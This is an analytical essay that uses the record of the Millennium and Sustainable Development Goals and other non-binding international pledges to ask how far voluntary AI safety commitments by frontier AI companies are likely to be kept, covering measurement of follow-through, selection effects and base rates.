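# What non-binding international development goals predict about voluntary AI safety commitments

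## What a non-binding pledge is and how its record is measured

A non-binding pledge is a public promise that no court or treaty body can enforce. Governments have made such pledges on poverty, foreign aid and the climate for decades, and researchers have had time to check many of them. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have made non-binding pledges about safety. Can the record of the older pledges help predict whether the companies will keep theirs?

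The most familiar older pledges are the United Nations' development goals. At the turn of the century, member states adopted the Millennium Development Goals, which set targets for 2015 such as halving the share of people in extreme poverty. They later adopted seventeen Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. A government that misses a target faces no fine or tribunal. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change uses a related method called pledge-and-review, in which each party sets its own pledge and reports on it, and others examine the report.

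A voluntary AI safety commitment is a non-binding pledge by an AI company about how it will test, secure, disclose or hold back its models. The White House obtained the first major set, eight commitments from leading developers, in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody created a way to monitor the commitments. Companies made further pledges at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House in 2026.

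### Follow-through, attainment and effect

Asking whether a pledge worked can mean asking about follow-through, attainment or effect. Follow-through means that the party did what it promised, whatever its reasons. Attainment means that a numerical target was reached, whether or not anyone's effort caused it. Effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the pledge.

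Two invented countries, Arland and Borland, each promise to cut extreme poverty from 40 percent of the population to 20 percent within fifteen years and to pay a cash benefit to poor households. Arland never pays the benefit, but a commodity boom that would have happened without the pledge brings poverty down to 18 percent. Borland pays the benefit, and would not have done so without the pledge. Its economy stagnates, and poverty ends at 27 percent. Without the benefit, it would have been 38 percent.

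| | Arland | Borland |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty at the start | 40% | 40% |
| Target | 20% | 20% |
| Poverty at the deadline | 18% | 27% |
| Poverty at the deadline with no pledge | 18% | 38% |
| Attainment | yes | no |
| Follow-through on the cash benefit | no | yes |
| Effect of the pledge on poverty | none | 11 points lower |

A ranking by attainment would put Arland first, although its pledge changed nothing. Parties can also do exactly what they promised and still fail to achieve what they cared about. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the International Whaling Convention, whose members kept fully to their catch quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

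In real cases, nobody can observe what poverty would have been without the pledge. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, suggest using either the state of affairs on the day of signing or a projection of the trend before it. They admit that both are crude. As the Arland example shows, a boom that begins after the signing breaks the earlier trend, so either method would credit the pledge with the boom's effects.

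Figures on follow-through come from self-reports, peer reviews and scorecards. In a self-report, a party gives its own account of whether it kept its promise. In a peer review, other parties to the same pledge examine its record. In a scorecard, an outside body publishes a grade or ranking. Each of these sources misses some things. Wang and colleagues based their scorecard on documents the companies had released, so a company that kept a commitment without disclosing it scored the same as one that did nothing. They recommended that companies publish reports after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether it had changed their conduct.

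Anyone measuring a pledge's record must also decide what counts as keeping it. Chayes and Chayes compare agreements to highway speed limits, which American police tend to enforce only when a driver goes well over the limit. They also warn that measuring too early will mislead when the promised change takes years. Strict and lenient counts of the same record can therefore differ widely even when everyone agrees on the facts.

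### What different promises cost

A disclosure promise is a promise to publish a document or report. An AI company makes one when it promises to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which AI dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Publishing takes some staff time and may cause some embarrassment, and anyone can check whether the document exists. Even promises that take this little effort are not always kept. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half the member states had fully met the requirement to report their yearly consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. Chayes and Chayes attribute this mainly to developing countries that lacked the technical means.

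A practice promise commits a party to an activity, such as testing a model before release. The activity uses resources every time and can delay a product, and outsiders see much less of it. A company can describe a token test in the same words as a thorough one.

In a restraint promise, a party agrees to give up something valuable, such as further development once a model crosses a danger threshold. Keeping the promise may require no sacrifice for years, but once the condition is met, the party can lose a lot of revenue and fall behind rivals who made no such promise. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would do better if all held back, but each does better by not holding back. One of his examples is Google, which announced in 2018, after employee protests, that it would not develop AI for weapons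 or surveillance. It removed that commitment in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

Restraint is in one respect the easiest thing to promise, because it requires little ability. Chayes and Chayes observe that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Destroying weapons, by contrast, takes skill and money, and cutting sulphur emissions means changing how power stations and drivers behave. But restraint does require a great deal of willingness, so an unbroken promise is weak evidence of that willingness until the condition that calls for restraint has arisen at least once.

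An outcome target is a promise to achieve a result, such as halving poverty by a given year. The party controls only part of what produces that result, and much of the rest depends on harvests, wars and world prices. Meeting the target may turn out to cost nothing, as in Arland, or more than any government would pay.

### Why anyone makes a promise that nobody can enforce

Governments choose non-binding agreements partly for speed. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) collected more than three thousand such agreements between the United States and other governments. They argue that presidents favour the form partly because it needs no approval from Congress and can cover practically any topic. The Clinton administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, and the Obama administration sent about five. Secretary of State John Kerry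 told Congress that the nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

Flexibility is another advantage, and it matters more to companies. Wang and colleagues note that a firm can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment. The same text can also serve in countries with different legal systems. Wildeford adds that nobody yet understands AI well enough to write good rules in advance, so a period of voluntary practice gives legislators something to copy. He cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through their own associations before regulators wrote them into law.

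These promises get their force largely from reputation. Bradley and colleagues point out that international law also often depends on reputation and reciprocity, so a non-binding agreement can work much as a treaty does. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, lists what a binding form still adds: reputational and reciprocal penalties for breaching a legal duty, and possible help from domestic courts.

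Companies also volunteer to avoid something worse. When American steelmakers pressed the Nixon administration for protection from imports, Japanese producers agreed to limit their sales to the United States. Chayes and Chayes remark that the producers might well have expected official quotas otherwise. Governments can also offer rewards. *The Regulation Dilemma* (Potoski and Prakash, 2004) describes incentives for businesses that police themselves and promptly report their own environmental violations. In AI, Wildeford sees an implicit threat that companies that backslide will face public anger and government action, but only if governments and the public are paying attention.

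Scholars have reached no consensus on why states choose non-binding pledges, according to Guzman and Meyer's *International Soft Law*. The motive still matters to a forecaster, because a promise tends to last as long as the reason for it. For example, a company that signed a pledge to head off a law has less reason to keep its pledge once the law looks unlikely.

### The managerial view and the selection argument

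Most of the theory about why parties keep or break promises concerns treaties, which are binding but which states seldom enforce by punishment. Chayes and Chayes argued that governments generally mean to honour the treaties they sign, because following an agreed rule saves officials from deciding the matter afresh each time, and because a text that took years to negotiate usually reflects the interests of the states that signed it. They attributed failures mostly to unclear wording, a lack of money, staff and technical knowledge, or social and economic change that takes longer than expected, rather than to cheating. They therefore favoured help and clearer terms over punishment. They conceded that nobody can verify the general level of compliance, and offered the propensity to comply as a working assumption.

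In a reply three years later, Downs and colleagues, who labelled this the managerial school, accepted that compliance was high but doubted that it meant much. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts, finds few, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose their agreements, so a low count of violations may show only that they promised what they would have done anyway. For example, most of the cuts in chlorofluorocarbon emissions came before ratification of the Montreal Protocol.

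The count omits what Downs and colleagues call depth, the distance between what an agreement requires and what the parties would have done without it. They modeled two states that agree to lower their tariffs. Each state gains if both comply, and gains more for a while if it alone cheats. The agreement holds only if a state that cheats would lose at least as much from the other's retaliation as it gained by cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. In their numerical example, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37 percent. A non-binding pledge carries no formal retaliation, so on this reasoning only shallow pledges will hold unless lost reputation or some other informal penalty is severe.

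The selection problem can be large in practice. A much-studied case is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, under which a government promises not to restrict payments for current transactions with other countries. In data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 percent. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) showed that much of the change came before signing. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed, because the IMF was encouraging countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. Comparing signatories with non-signatories therefore mixes the effect of signing with differences that already existed between the two groups.

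Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a promise can both screen and constrain. A government that expects to be penalized for breaking its promise may change its policies before it signs, in which case the early improvement is part of the promise's effect. The size of the effect remained in dispute. Simmons had earlier estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, while von Stein's method gave 13. Simmons and Hopkins attributed most of that gap to modelling choices other than the correction for selection. They found that, within von Stein's own model, this correction lowered the estimate only from about 16 points to 13.

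Even with three decades of data, specialists' estimates of the effect of a single treaty clause differed by a factor of two. The 2023 AI commitments have sixteen signatories and a little over three years of history, which is enough to count how often signatories followed through but far too little for a comparable estimate of the commitments' effect.

The managerial explanations have not held up equally well. Downs and colleagues found that the worst violators of fisheries agreements were often developed states that could have monitored their catches had they wanted to. They blamed most trade violations on domestic interest groups that wanted protection. Lack of means will also be a poor excuse for the richest AI companies. Unclear terms are a better excuse, since Wang and colleagues judged that the 2023 commitments were often worded too vaguely to establish what would satisfy them.

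Expectations should be lower for pledges than for treaties because pledges are easier to make. Ratifying a treaty takes political effort, and Simmons and Hopkins argue that this deters governments that do not intend to comply. A pledge needs only an announcement, so more parties with no firm plan to deliver will make one, and some of them will promise more than they would have in a treaty.

### Base rates and the choice of comparison

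A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which something happened, used as the starting point of a forecast. If parties kept 60 of 100 comparable promises, a forecaster starts at 60 percent for the next one and then adjusts for whatever is unusual about it. The main difficulty is deciding which promises are comparable.

Compliance can differ greatly between rules on the same subject, as it did with oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect, even though the equipment was expensive. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator some $20,000 a day. A forecaster who grouped both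 rules under "shipping and oil" would average a near-total failure with a near-total success, and the result would not describe either rule.

If parties promise only what suits them, as the selection argument holds, a high rate of follow-through is still a good guide to whether they will keep another promise of the same depth, but a bad guide for a more demanding one. For example, a company's record of publishing reports on time helps forecast whether its next report will be on time, but is very weak evidence of whether it would halt a profitable model.

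Choosing comparison cases also involves a trade-off between similarity and number. The closest comparison for an AI company's promise is another AI company's promise, but in a class of seven cases a single broken promise changes the rate by 14 percentage points. Government pledges on aid, poverty and climate supply many more cases and a much longer record, but they are less similar. Voluntary environmental programmes fall somewhere between, since the participants are companies and there are years of results to count.

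## The Millennium Development Goals, 2000 to 2015

### What governments agreed

In September 2000 the leaders of 189 countries approved the United Nations Millennium Declaration, and officials turned its promises into eight Millennium Development Goals. The goals covered poverty and hunger, primary schooling, gender equality, child mortality, maternal health, AIDS and other diseases, the environment, and a "global partnership for development". Most of their targets were due in 2015.

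*The Millennium Development Goals and Education* (Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues, 2019) traces the goals' wording to a nearly identical list that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, issued in 1996 to shape its members' aid policies. Donors wrote that list with very little input from recipient countries. Officials did not agree on the precise indicators until 2001, at a World Bank conference. Only the last of the eight goals measured anything that donors did. By the time of the United Nations' *Millennium Development Goals* (2014) progress chart, there were 21 targets and 60 indicators.

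Nearly all of the MDG targets were for outcomes. No government promised to build a certain number of clinics or spend a certain share of its budget on schools, so there was little follow-through to check, and the official record shows whether targets were met. The goals also didn't divide the work between governments. Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein argue in *How Should MDG Implementation Be Measured* that leaders never intended the goals as planning targets, but as political commitments that set priorities, and that they should be judged by whether progress became faster. Promises by AI companies are easier to check for follow-through, because each has a named signatory and most describe something the company will do.

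Statisticians did the monitoring, and governments did not formally review one another. A group of experts from international agencies, led by the UN secretariat, compiled the figures and reported on them regularly. The share of developing countries with at least two data points for 16 or more of 22 selected indicators rose from only 2 percent in 2003 to 79 percent by 2014, according to the UN's final account, *The Millennium Development Goals Report 2015* (2015). Large gaps still remained. Between 2002 and 2011, 57 countries produced one poverty estimate or none, and only around 60 countries registered births and deaths well enough to measure child mortality directly. The rest relied mostly on household surveys and censuses, and later revisions could be large. In 2010 the UN estimated child mortality in developing countries in 2009 at 66 deaths per 1,000 births, but its 2015 data put the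 2009 rate at 58.

### Which targets the world met

The table covers ten of the main targets, using figures from the United Nations report. The starting point is 1990 and the deadline is 2015 unless the table gives another date.

| Target | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the share of people in extreme poverty | 47% to 14% in developing regions | Met in 2010 |
| Halve the share of people who are undernourished | 23.3% to 12.9% in developing regions | Narrowly missed |
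| All children complete primary school | Enrolment rose from 80% to 91% in developing regions | Missed |
| End the gap between girls and boys in schooling | Closed for developing regions as a whole | Met |
| Cut under-five mortality by two-thirds | 90 to 43 deaths per 1,000 births | Missed |
| Cut maternal mortality by three-quarters | Down 45% by 2013 | Missed |
| Halt and begin to reverse the spread of HIV | New infections fell about 40% from 2000 to 2013 | Met on this measure |
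| HIV treatment for all who need it by 2010 (added in 2005) | 36% of people with HIV in developing regions had treatment in 2013 | Missed |
| Halve the share of people without safe drinking water | 24% to 9% | Met |
| Halve the share of people without basic sanitation | One person in three still lacked it in 2015 | Missed |

The world met four of the ten targets. China accounted for much of the fall in poverty, but developing regions other than China also more than halved their poverty rate, from 41 to 18 percent.

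Counting countries instead of global totals gives a much lower success rate. *Change of Pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2017) found that only 17 of the 147 developing countries with data cut maternal mortality by three-quarters, and that 12 of 48 African countries met the child mortality target. A forecaster looking for a base rate could take 40 percent from the table or 12 percent from the maternal mortality count, depending on whether the promise was made collectively or by each government individually.

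The choice of 1990 as the starting point also affects the score, because it counts ten years of progress from before the goals existed. *The impact of the worldwide Millennium Development Goals campaign* (Cha, 2017) illustrates this with Egypt and Senegal. Egypt's under-five mortality fell from 86 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 44 in 2000 and 21 in 2011, well below its 2015 target of 29, but it would also have reached about 21 if the trend of the 1990s had continued. Senegal's rate fell from 136 in 1990 to 130 in 2000 and 65 in 2011. That was still above its target of 45, but far below the roughly 124 that its earlier trend would have produced. Egypt therefore scores better against the targets, even though only Senegal's progress sped up after 2000.

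The same thing happened in whole regions. Before the declaration, Latin America and the Caribbean had covered 53 percent of the distance to the child mortality target, and sub-Saharan Africa had covered 11 percent. Over the next ten years they covered similar distances, 30 and 33 percent respectively.

### The lives-saved estimate

*Change of pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2018), an update of their 2017 working paper, is the most thorough attempt to measure how the pace of progress changed. McArthur had a stake in the question because from 2002 he managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised the UN on how to achieve the goals. He disclosed this in the working paper.

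Their core sample was 154 countries that the World Bank classed as developing in 2000, 65 of them low-income. For each indicator, they counted the countries whose progress sped up after 2000, tested whether the average country's annual rate of progress had changed, and converted the changes into numbers of people.

For child mortality, the conversion works roughly as follows. If M is the number of children per 1,000 births who die before the age of five, the average yearly decline r during the 1990s is the value that solves

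M(2000) = M(1990) × (1 − r)^10.

If mortality had kept falling at the same annual rate r, it would have been M(2000) × (1 − r)^t t years after 2000. The gap between this and the actual rate, multiplied by births that year and divided by 1,000, gives the lives saved that year. Adding up the years and countries gives the total.

McArthur and Rasmussen ran this calculation with two past trends, the average for 1990 to 2000 and the average for 1996 to 2001. They chose the second because progress in the early 1990s had been unusually slow and because few people referred to the goals before 2002. The choice of trend matters a good deal. An invented country, for example, might have 150 deaths per 1,000 births in 2000, a million births every year, and mortality that falls at the average rates McArthur and Rasmussen found for low-income countries.

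| | Decline per year | Deaths per 1,000 births in 2015 | Lives saved by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual path | 4.34% | 77 | |
| 1990–2000 trend continues | 2.01% | 111 | about 310,000 |
| 1996–2001 trend continues from 2001 | 3.16% | 92 | about 130,000 |

The later trend is steeper, so it leaves less than half as many lives to explain.

McArthur and Rasmussen estimated that 20.9 to 30.3 million additional lives were saved across the countries and causes of death they covered, about two-thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Their Brookings Institution commentary, *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era*, breaks this down into 9.7 to 18.7 million children, 7.7 million people with HIV, 3.2 million with tuberculosis and 0.4 to 0.66 million mothers. Another 8.8 million children would have lived if every country had met the child mortality target.

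The AIDS figure was calculated differently from the others because there were too few usable data on AIDS deaths before 2000 to establish a trend. The 2017 version instead used an estimate by UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, of the deaths averted by antiretroviral treatment. The original goal was only to halt the spread of the virus. Governments added the treatment target in 2005, after new international health funds had begun paying for the drugs.

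Other indicators changed less. At least 74 million more children finished primary school than earlier trends implied. The working paper had put this at 111 million, before a year of revised data. Extreme poverty fell faster in most regions, though only 36 countries had enough data for a country-level test. Results for undernourishment, water and sanitation were mixed, and progress on environmental indicators did not accelerate systematically. Developing countries lost more than 700,000 square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2015.

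Whether the world met a target did not always show whether progress had sped up. The world met its drinking water target, yet by the 2017 estimate 99 million fewer people had safe water than if the 1990s trend had continued. It missed the child mortality target, even though progress had sped up sharply in the poorest countries. Child mortality fell faster after 2000 than before in 56 of the 65 low-income countries but in only 38 of the 89 middle-income ones, and progress slowed in Latin America.

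Measuring child mortality in percentage declines, as McArthur and Rasmussen do, favours the finding of acceleration. By that measure the 2000s were the fastest period since the 1970s, but in deaths per 1,000 births the largest yearly falls came in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They defend percentages on medical grounds, because basic immunisation can take a country from 200 deaths to 160, while the same 20 percent cut from 10 to 8 probably requires more sophisticated care for newborns. The argument is reasonable, but a country whose death rate falls by the same amount each year will appear to accelerate under this measure.

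### Did the goals cause the acceleration?

McArthur and Rasmussen say that they did not test for causality. Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, came closer by looking for the point between 1992 and 2008 when the trend in each of 19 indicators most likely changed. A change in 2000 or earlier could not have resulted from the declaration. He ran the analysis for the poorest countries and for developing countries as a whole, both with and without the countries that most influenced the result.

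In all four versions, about half the indicators never changed pace, and about a third sped up before 2001, including infant and under-five mortality. The only indicator that consistently accelerated from 2001 was the burden of debt payments, which is also the one that creditors can reduce themselves. Friedman suggests that the early accelerations reflect how officials selected the goals. Many came from campaigns already under way, such as the 1990 World Summit for Children, which had set ten-year targets for health, nutrition and education.

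McArthur and Rasmussen object to judging the goals by the year in which the trend changed. If progress slumped in the mid-1990s, recovered, and then settled at twice its old speed after 2000, Friedman's test would date the change to about 1995 and so would not attribute the lasting increase to the goals. They also criticise his use of HIV prevalence, the share of people living with the virus, because treatment keeps infected people alive and so does not directly lower it.

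The two sides disagree mostly about which question to ask, since both find that the decline in child mortality began to accelerate before the declaration. Friedman's findings are strong evidence against the claim that the goals started this acceleration. They are of little help in judging whether the goals sustained it, a possibility he explicitly leaves open. He also did not separately analyse sub-Saharan Africa, where most of the later gains occurred.

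Declan French, a lecturer in finance at Queen's University Belfast, studied whether the goals changed child mortality trends in 129 developing countries. He summarises the study in *Did the Millennium Development Goals change trends in child mortality?*, an article for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank. He reasoned that if governments and aid agencies had responded to the declaration as intended, health spending, clean water, sanitation and immunisation should all have improved faster after 2000, and child deaths should have fallen as a result. Child mortality did fall faster from 2000 to 2010. But of the inputs he tested, only public health spending and immunisation with the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine improved faster, and neither explained the fall in deaths. Economic growth explained more of it than anything else. French concluded that the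 goals had not changed the trend.

His list of inputs does not include insecticide-treated bed nets or AIDS treatment, two of the largest health programmes of the period. McArthur and Rasmussen also point out that growth alone would have to explain why child survival and schooling accelerated while access to water did not. Still, French's result is a serious problem for anyone who credits the goals with the whole acceleration, because part of it may have come from a boom like Arland's.

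Cha went furthest in the other direction. He projected each country's 1990s trend forward and attributed the whole difference between projection and result to what he called the worldwide campaign. He estimated that the campaign added a little over four years of extra progress on both maternal and child mortality in sub-Saharan Africa, and much less in other regions. Even the African result was imprecise. His central estimate was 131 fewer maternal deaths per 100,000 births, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 38 more deaths to 300 fewer.

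Botswana shows how badly this method can go wrong. Maternal mortality there rose from 140 per 100,000 births in 1990 to 350 in 2000, as AIDS spread. Extending that trend gives 867 deaths per 100,000 births in 2010. The actual figure was 160, so under this method the campaign prevented 707 deaths per 100,000 births, about twice the country's rate in 2000. Few epidemiologists would expect an epidemic to keep growing at its early pace for another decade, even without the Millennium Declaration. Some recovery was likely anyway where the 1990s were exceptionally bad, as they were in much of Africa, and a before-and-after comparison counts that recovery as an effect of the campaign.

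No group of countries was left out of the goals to serve as a comparison. Friedman partly made up for this by testing indicators that were not in the goals, and nearly all of them showed no change in pace. This suggests that something specific to the chosen subjects had sped them up during the 1990s. If it was that decade's campaigns, earlier non-binding pledges may have had an effect that every study measuring from 2000 includes in the background trend. Growth and recovery inflate the estimated effect of the goals, while earlier pledges, or a slowdown that the goals prevented, would shrink it.

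Narrower cases offer better evidence because the steps between promise and result are visible. In 2005 the UN Millennium Project recommended mass distribution of bed nets, and the United States launched a large malaria programme soon afterwards. McArthur and Rasmussen calculate that among the 23 countries with most of the world's malaria deaths, the yearly decline rose from 2.7 percent in 2000–2005 to 5.6 percent in 2005–2013. According to the United Nations, enrolment figures gathered for monitoring showed how far Kenya's dry north lagged behind, and the government responded with school meals, low-cost boarding schools and mobile schools. Both accounts come from people close to the goals, so they deserve some caution, but they describe a plausible mechanism in which the goal drew attention to a number and somebody with a budget acted on it.

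### Schooling that counted and schooling that did not

If such goals work by drawing attention to numbers, areas without a numerical target may do worse as a result. Bisbee and colleagues tested this in education, where the goals covered primary but not secondary school.

They began with a formal model. A leader has a budget B to divide between primary schooling (p), secondary and higher schooling (h), and private favours (t) for each member of the group that keeps her in power. She keeps whatever is left. If that group makes up a share ω of the people with a say in who rules, her payoff is

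B − p − h − ωt.

ω is small in an autocracy that depends on a few insiders and larger in a more accountable government. If primary schooling reaches a threshold p̄, the goals add a reward β, which could be aid, praise abroad or popularity at home.

If the country is already above the threshold, nothing changes. If the threshold is so high that the leader would lose office by reaching it, she ignores it. For thresholds in between, she raises primary schooling exactly to the threshold. Her supporters now get more from primary schools, so she can cut secondary schooling and private favours without losing their support. The model also predicts that accountable governments will react less, because they already provide more primary schooling and are closer to the threshold.

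Bisbee and colleagues tested the predictions with enrolment data for 114 countries from 1980 to 2010, using statistical estimates where data were missing. Primary enrolment grew faster after 2000, most of all in countries whose governments published little economic data. The gap between primary and secondary enrolment also widened relative to each country's own trend. In one version of the analysis, this gap widened by about 4.4 points in non-democracies and hardly at all in democracies.

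Secondary enrolment in the full sample averaged 59 percent before 2000 and 72 percent afterwards, so the substitution claim is that it would have risen further without the goals. When Bisbee and colleagues analysed secondary enrolment by itself, they found no clear change after 2000 once they allowed for aid. The case for substitution therefore depends on the balance between primary and secondary schooling. Their analysis also marks the goals only as "the year 2000 or later", which leaves it open to the same doubts as the mortality studies, and they make no causal claim. They also do not conclude that the shift was harmful, since children who finish primary school can go on to secondary school later.

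Even so, the finding is directly relevant to AI companies, because the scorecards that grade them mostly count what they publish. A company that wants a better grade can move staff from unscored safety work to writing the documents that are scored. If the model is right, this is most likely where few people inside or outside the company could notice the shift.

Aid for primary schooling rose after 2000, especially for countries with low enrolment, but Bisbee and colleagues found no robust evidence that this aid caused the rise in enrolment. They think the goals more likely worked by spreading information, which would explain why the response was strongest in countries where the public had known least about their government's performance.

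## The Sustainable Development Goals and their voluntary national reviews

The Sustainable Development Goals run from 2015 to 2030 and cover many more subjects than the Millennium Development Goals. The UN General Assembly adopted 17 goals with 169 targets, about eight times as many targets as before, and officials track them with 231 indicators. The goals still cover poverty, hunger, health and schooling, and governments added subjects such as energy, cities and industry. According to *The Sustainable Development Goals as a Transformative Force* (Biermann, Hickmann and Sénit, 2022), the UN had never before promoted goals on inequality or good governance in this form.

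The older targets were mostly for developing countries, while the new ones apply to all countries. Rich countries still have plenty to do. Finland, Sweden and Denmark lead the yearly ranking by the Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), but even they struggle with consumption, climate and biodiversity, according to *SDSN report confirms strong global commitment to SDGs despite headwinds*, a news item from the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

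Governments also have wide discretion over what they promise. Each sets its own national targets, guided by the global ones, and chooses which indicators to follow. Belarus has a national list of 246 indicators, for example, while Papua New Guinea wrote 84 into its development plan, according to the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs' yearly survey, the *2025 Voluntary National Reviews Synthesis Report* (2025). One global target is to halve poverty as each country defines it. This freedom makes follow-through hard to judge, because a government can pick the parts of the agenda that match what it already planned to do.

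### Where the targets stand

The UN has enough trend data to assess 139 of the 169 targets. The table compares the results in the United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) with the previous year's results, as reported in VOV World's *Five years to go, UN sounds alarm on SDG progress*.

| Progress since 2015 | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| On track or moderate progress | 35% | 36% |
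| Marginal progress | 31% | 32% |
| No progress | 17% | 17% |
| Worse than in 2015 | 18% | 15% |

The top row combines the 15 percent of targets that were on track in 2026 with the 21 percent that showed moderate progress. The on-track share was 17 percent in the UN's 2024 report, according to The Express Tribune (2024), so it hardly changed in two years. SDSN projects that the world will meet 16 percent of the targets by 2030. A forecaster could therefore use about one in six as a provisional base rate for attainment, well below the four in ten for the main Millennium targets.

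Some outcomes are still very far from their targets. Maternal mortality fell from 228 deaths per 100,000 births in 2015 to 197 in 2023, and the target is 70. To reach it, the rate would have to fall by 14.8 percent every year until 2030, about eight times the pace since 2015. The share of people who are undernourished rose from 7.7 percent in 2015 to 8.2 percent in 2024. Under-five mortality fell by about 1.5 percent a year between 2015 and 2024 (13 percent in total), compared with about 2.9 percent a year between 1990 and 2015. Several scholars proposed judging the Millennium Development Goals by whether progress accelerated. By that test, the Sustainable Development Goals have so far failed on child survival at the global level.

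These figures measure attainment, and outside events explain some of the shortfall. Extreme poverty fell from nearly 14 percent of the world's population in 2015 to roughly 11 percent in 2019, jumped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and is now about 10 percent. Wars and a record fall in foreign aid have also set countries back. Some governments may have done a great deal and, like Borland, had a real effect despite missing the target.

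The same caution applies to the successes. Internet use rose from 40 to 74 percent of the world's population, but it would surely have risen a lot without a UN target. By 2024, 134 countries had met the child mortality target of 25 deaths per 1,000 births, but rich countries had reached that level long before 2015.

### Talk, laws and budgets

Another way to judge the goals is by whether they change what governments do. Biermann and colleagues led a team of 61 scholars who reviewed more than 3,000 studies on this question. They distinguished three kinds of impact. Discursive impact is a change in how people talk about policy, such as a ministry citing the goals in a strategy paper. Normative impact is a change in laws and policies, such as a parliament tightening a pollution law because of the goals. Institutional impact is a change in the organisations that carry out those laws and policies,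 such as a government setting up an office to coordinate work on the goals.

They found that the goals had largely affected how institutions talked. Governments, cities and companies had begun to use the language of the goals, but changes in law were rare. Many governments created units or committees for the goals, but these often reproduced earlier structures or had little power. Governments tended to work on the goals they had already prioritised. Apart from a few local cases, there was hardly any evidence that they had reallocated significant amounts of money. UN agencies also aligned their documents with the goals but made only modest changes to how they operated.

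Where Biermann and colleagues did see reforms, the reforms had often started before 2015, much as Friedman had found with the Millennium Development Goals.

It may have been too early to tell whether the goals would work. The search for studies ended in April 2021, less than six years after governments adopted the goals, and papers published by then often described events from a year or more before. A government that took the goals seriously in 2016 would first have needed to write a strategy, then fit it into a budget cycle and get laws through parliament. So one would expect mostly discursive impact by 2021, even if the goals were going to work. Biermann and colleagues accept part of this argument and leave open whether the new language would lead to deeper change.

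The timing objection is a good one, but many of the studies were also biased in the other direction. They assumed that if a policy matched the goals and came after 2015, the goals had caused it. This should have made the goals look more influential than they were, yet the reviewers still found little influence.

*Accelerating Progress on SDGs Requires Greater Analysis of Countries' SDG Implementation Policies* (Elder, 2025) offers the best evidence that governments acted on the goals. It draws on counts of the policies that governments listed in their official reports on the goals. The G20 countries, excluding the United States, listed 3,579 separate domestic policies between 2016 and 2021, or about 199 each. Nearly half were major laws, strategies or enforcement measures, and another 12 percent involved taxes, spending or finance. Elder concludes that a lack of policies is probably not why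 the goals are off track. The policies may be too weak, underfunded or poorly implemented.

Elder's figures don't show that the goals produced these policies, and he doesn't claim they do. Only 32 percent of the policies came with a date, and just over 55 percent of those were from 2015 or later. So only about 18 percent of all the listed policies are known to be that recent, and governments may have adopted many of those for other reasons. The goals are also so broad that nearly any policy contributes to one of them. The United Nations' *UN forum concludes with renewed commitment to accelerate action* (2026) lists a carbon market in Egypt as a national achievement, along with Senegal's plan to use its new oil and gas production to drive growth. Elder's counts also come from the same years as the studies that Biermann and colleagues reviewed, so they can't show whether deeper change came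 later.

There are some newer signs that governments are budgeting for the goals. UN DESA reports that the Philippines set aside 20 percent of its revenue from excise taxes on alcohol, heated tobacco and vaping products for the goals, and that Ethiopia sends part of its capital budget to regional and municipal governments to speed up progress. *Summary of the 2026 Session of the High-level Political Forum* (Jungcurt, 2026), an independent record of the UN's yearly meeting on the goals, reports that Brazil, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau use the goals to guide their budgets. Some reforms may not change spending. Seychelles, for example, tags its budget by goal, which a finance ministry can do without moving any money. All of these examples come from governments' own accounts, so they weaken the 2022 finding only a little.

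### How a voluntary national review works

The official reports that Elder used are voluntary national reviews, in which a government describes its own progress on the goals. A government volunteers to report, prepares its review at home, and presents it at the High-level Political Forum, which meets in New York each July. Thirty-six countries presented reviews in 2026.

Voluntary national reviews have no fixed schedule. By UN DESA's count, which includes the European Union, 10 countries had reported four times by the end of the 2025 session, 43 three times, 95 twice and 43 once. Uruguay presented its fifth review in 2026.

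The reviews also have no required content or format. The UN Secretary-General has issued guidelines, but they are voluntary too, so a government can submit either a detailed audit or a brochure and have it count as one review. Many reviews run to more than 100 or 200 pages, and Indonesia's 2021 review had 730 with its appendix.

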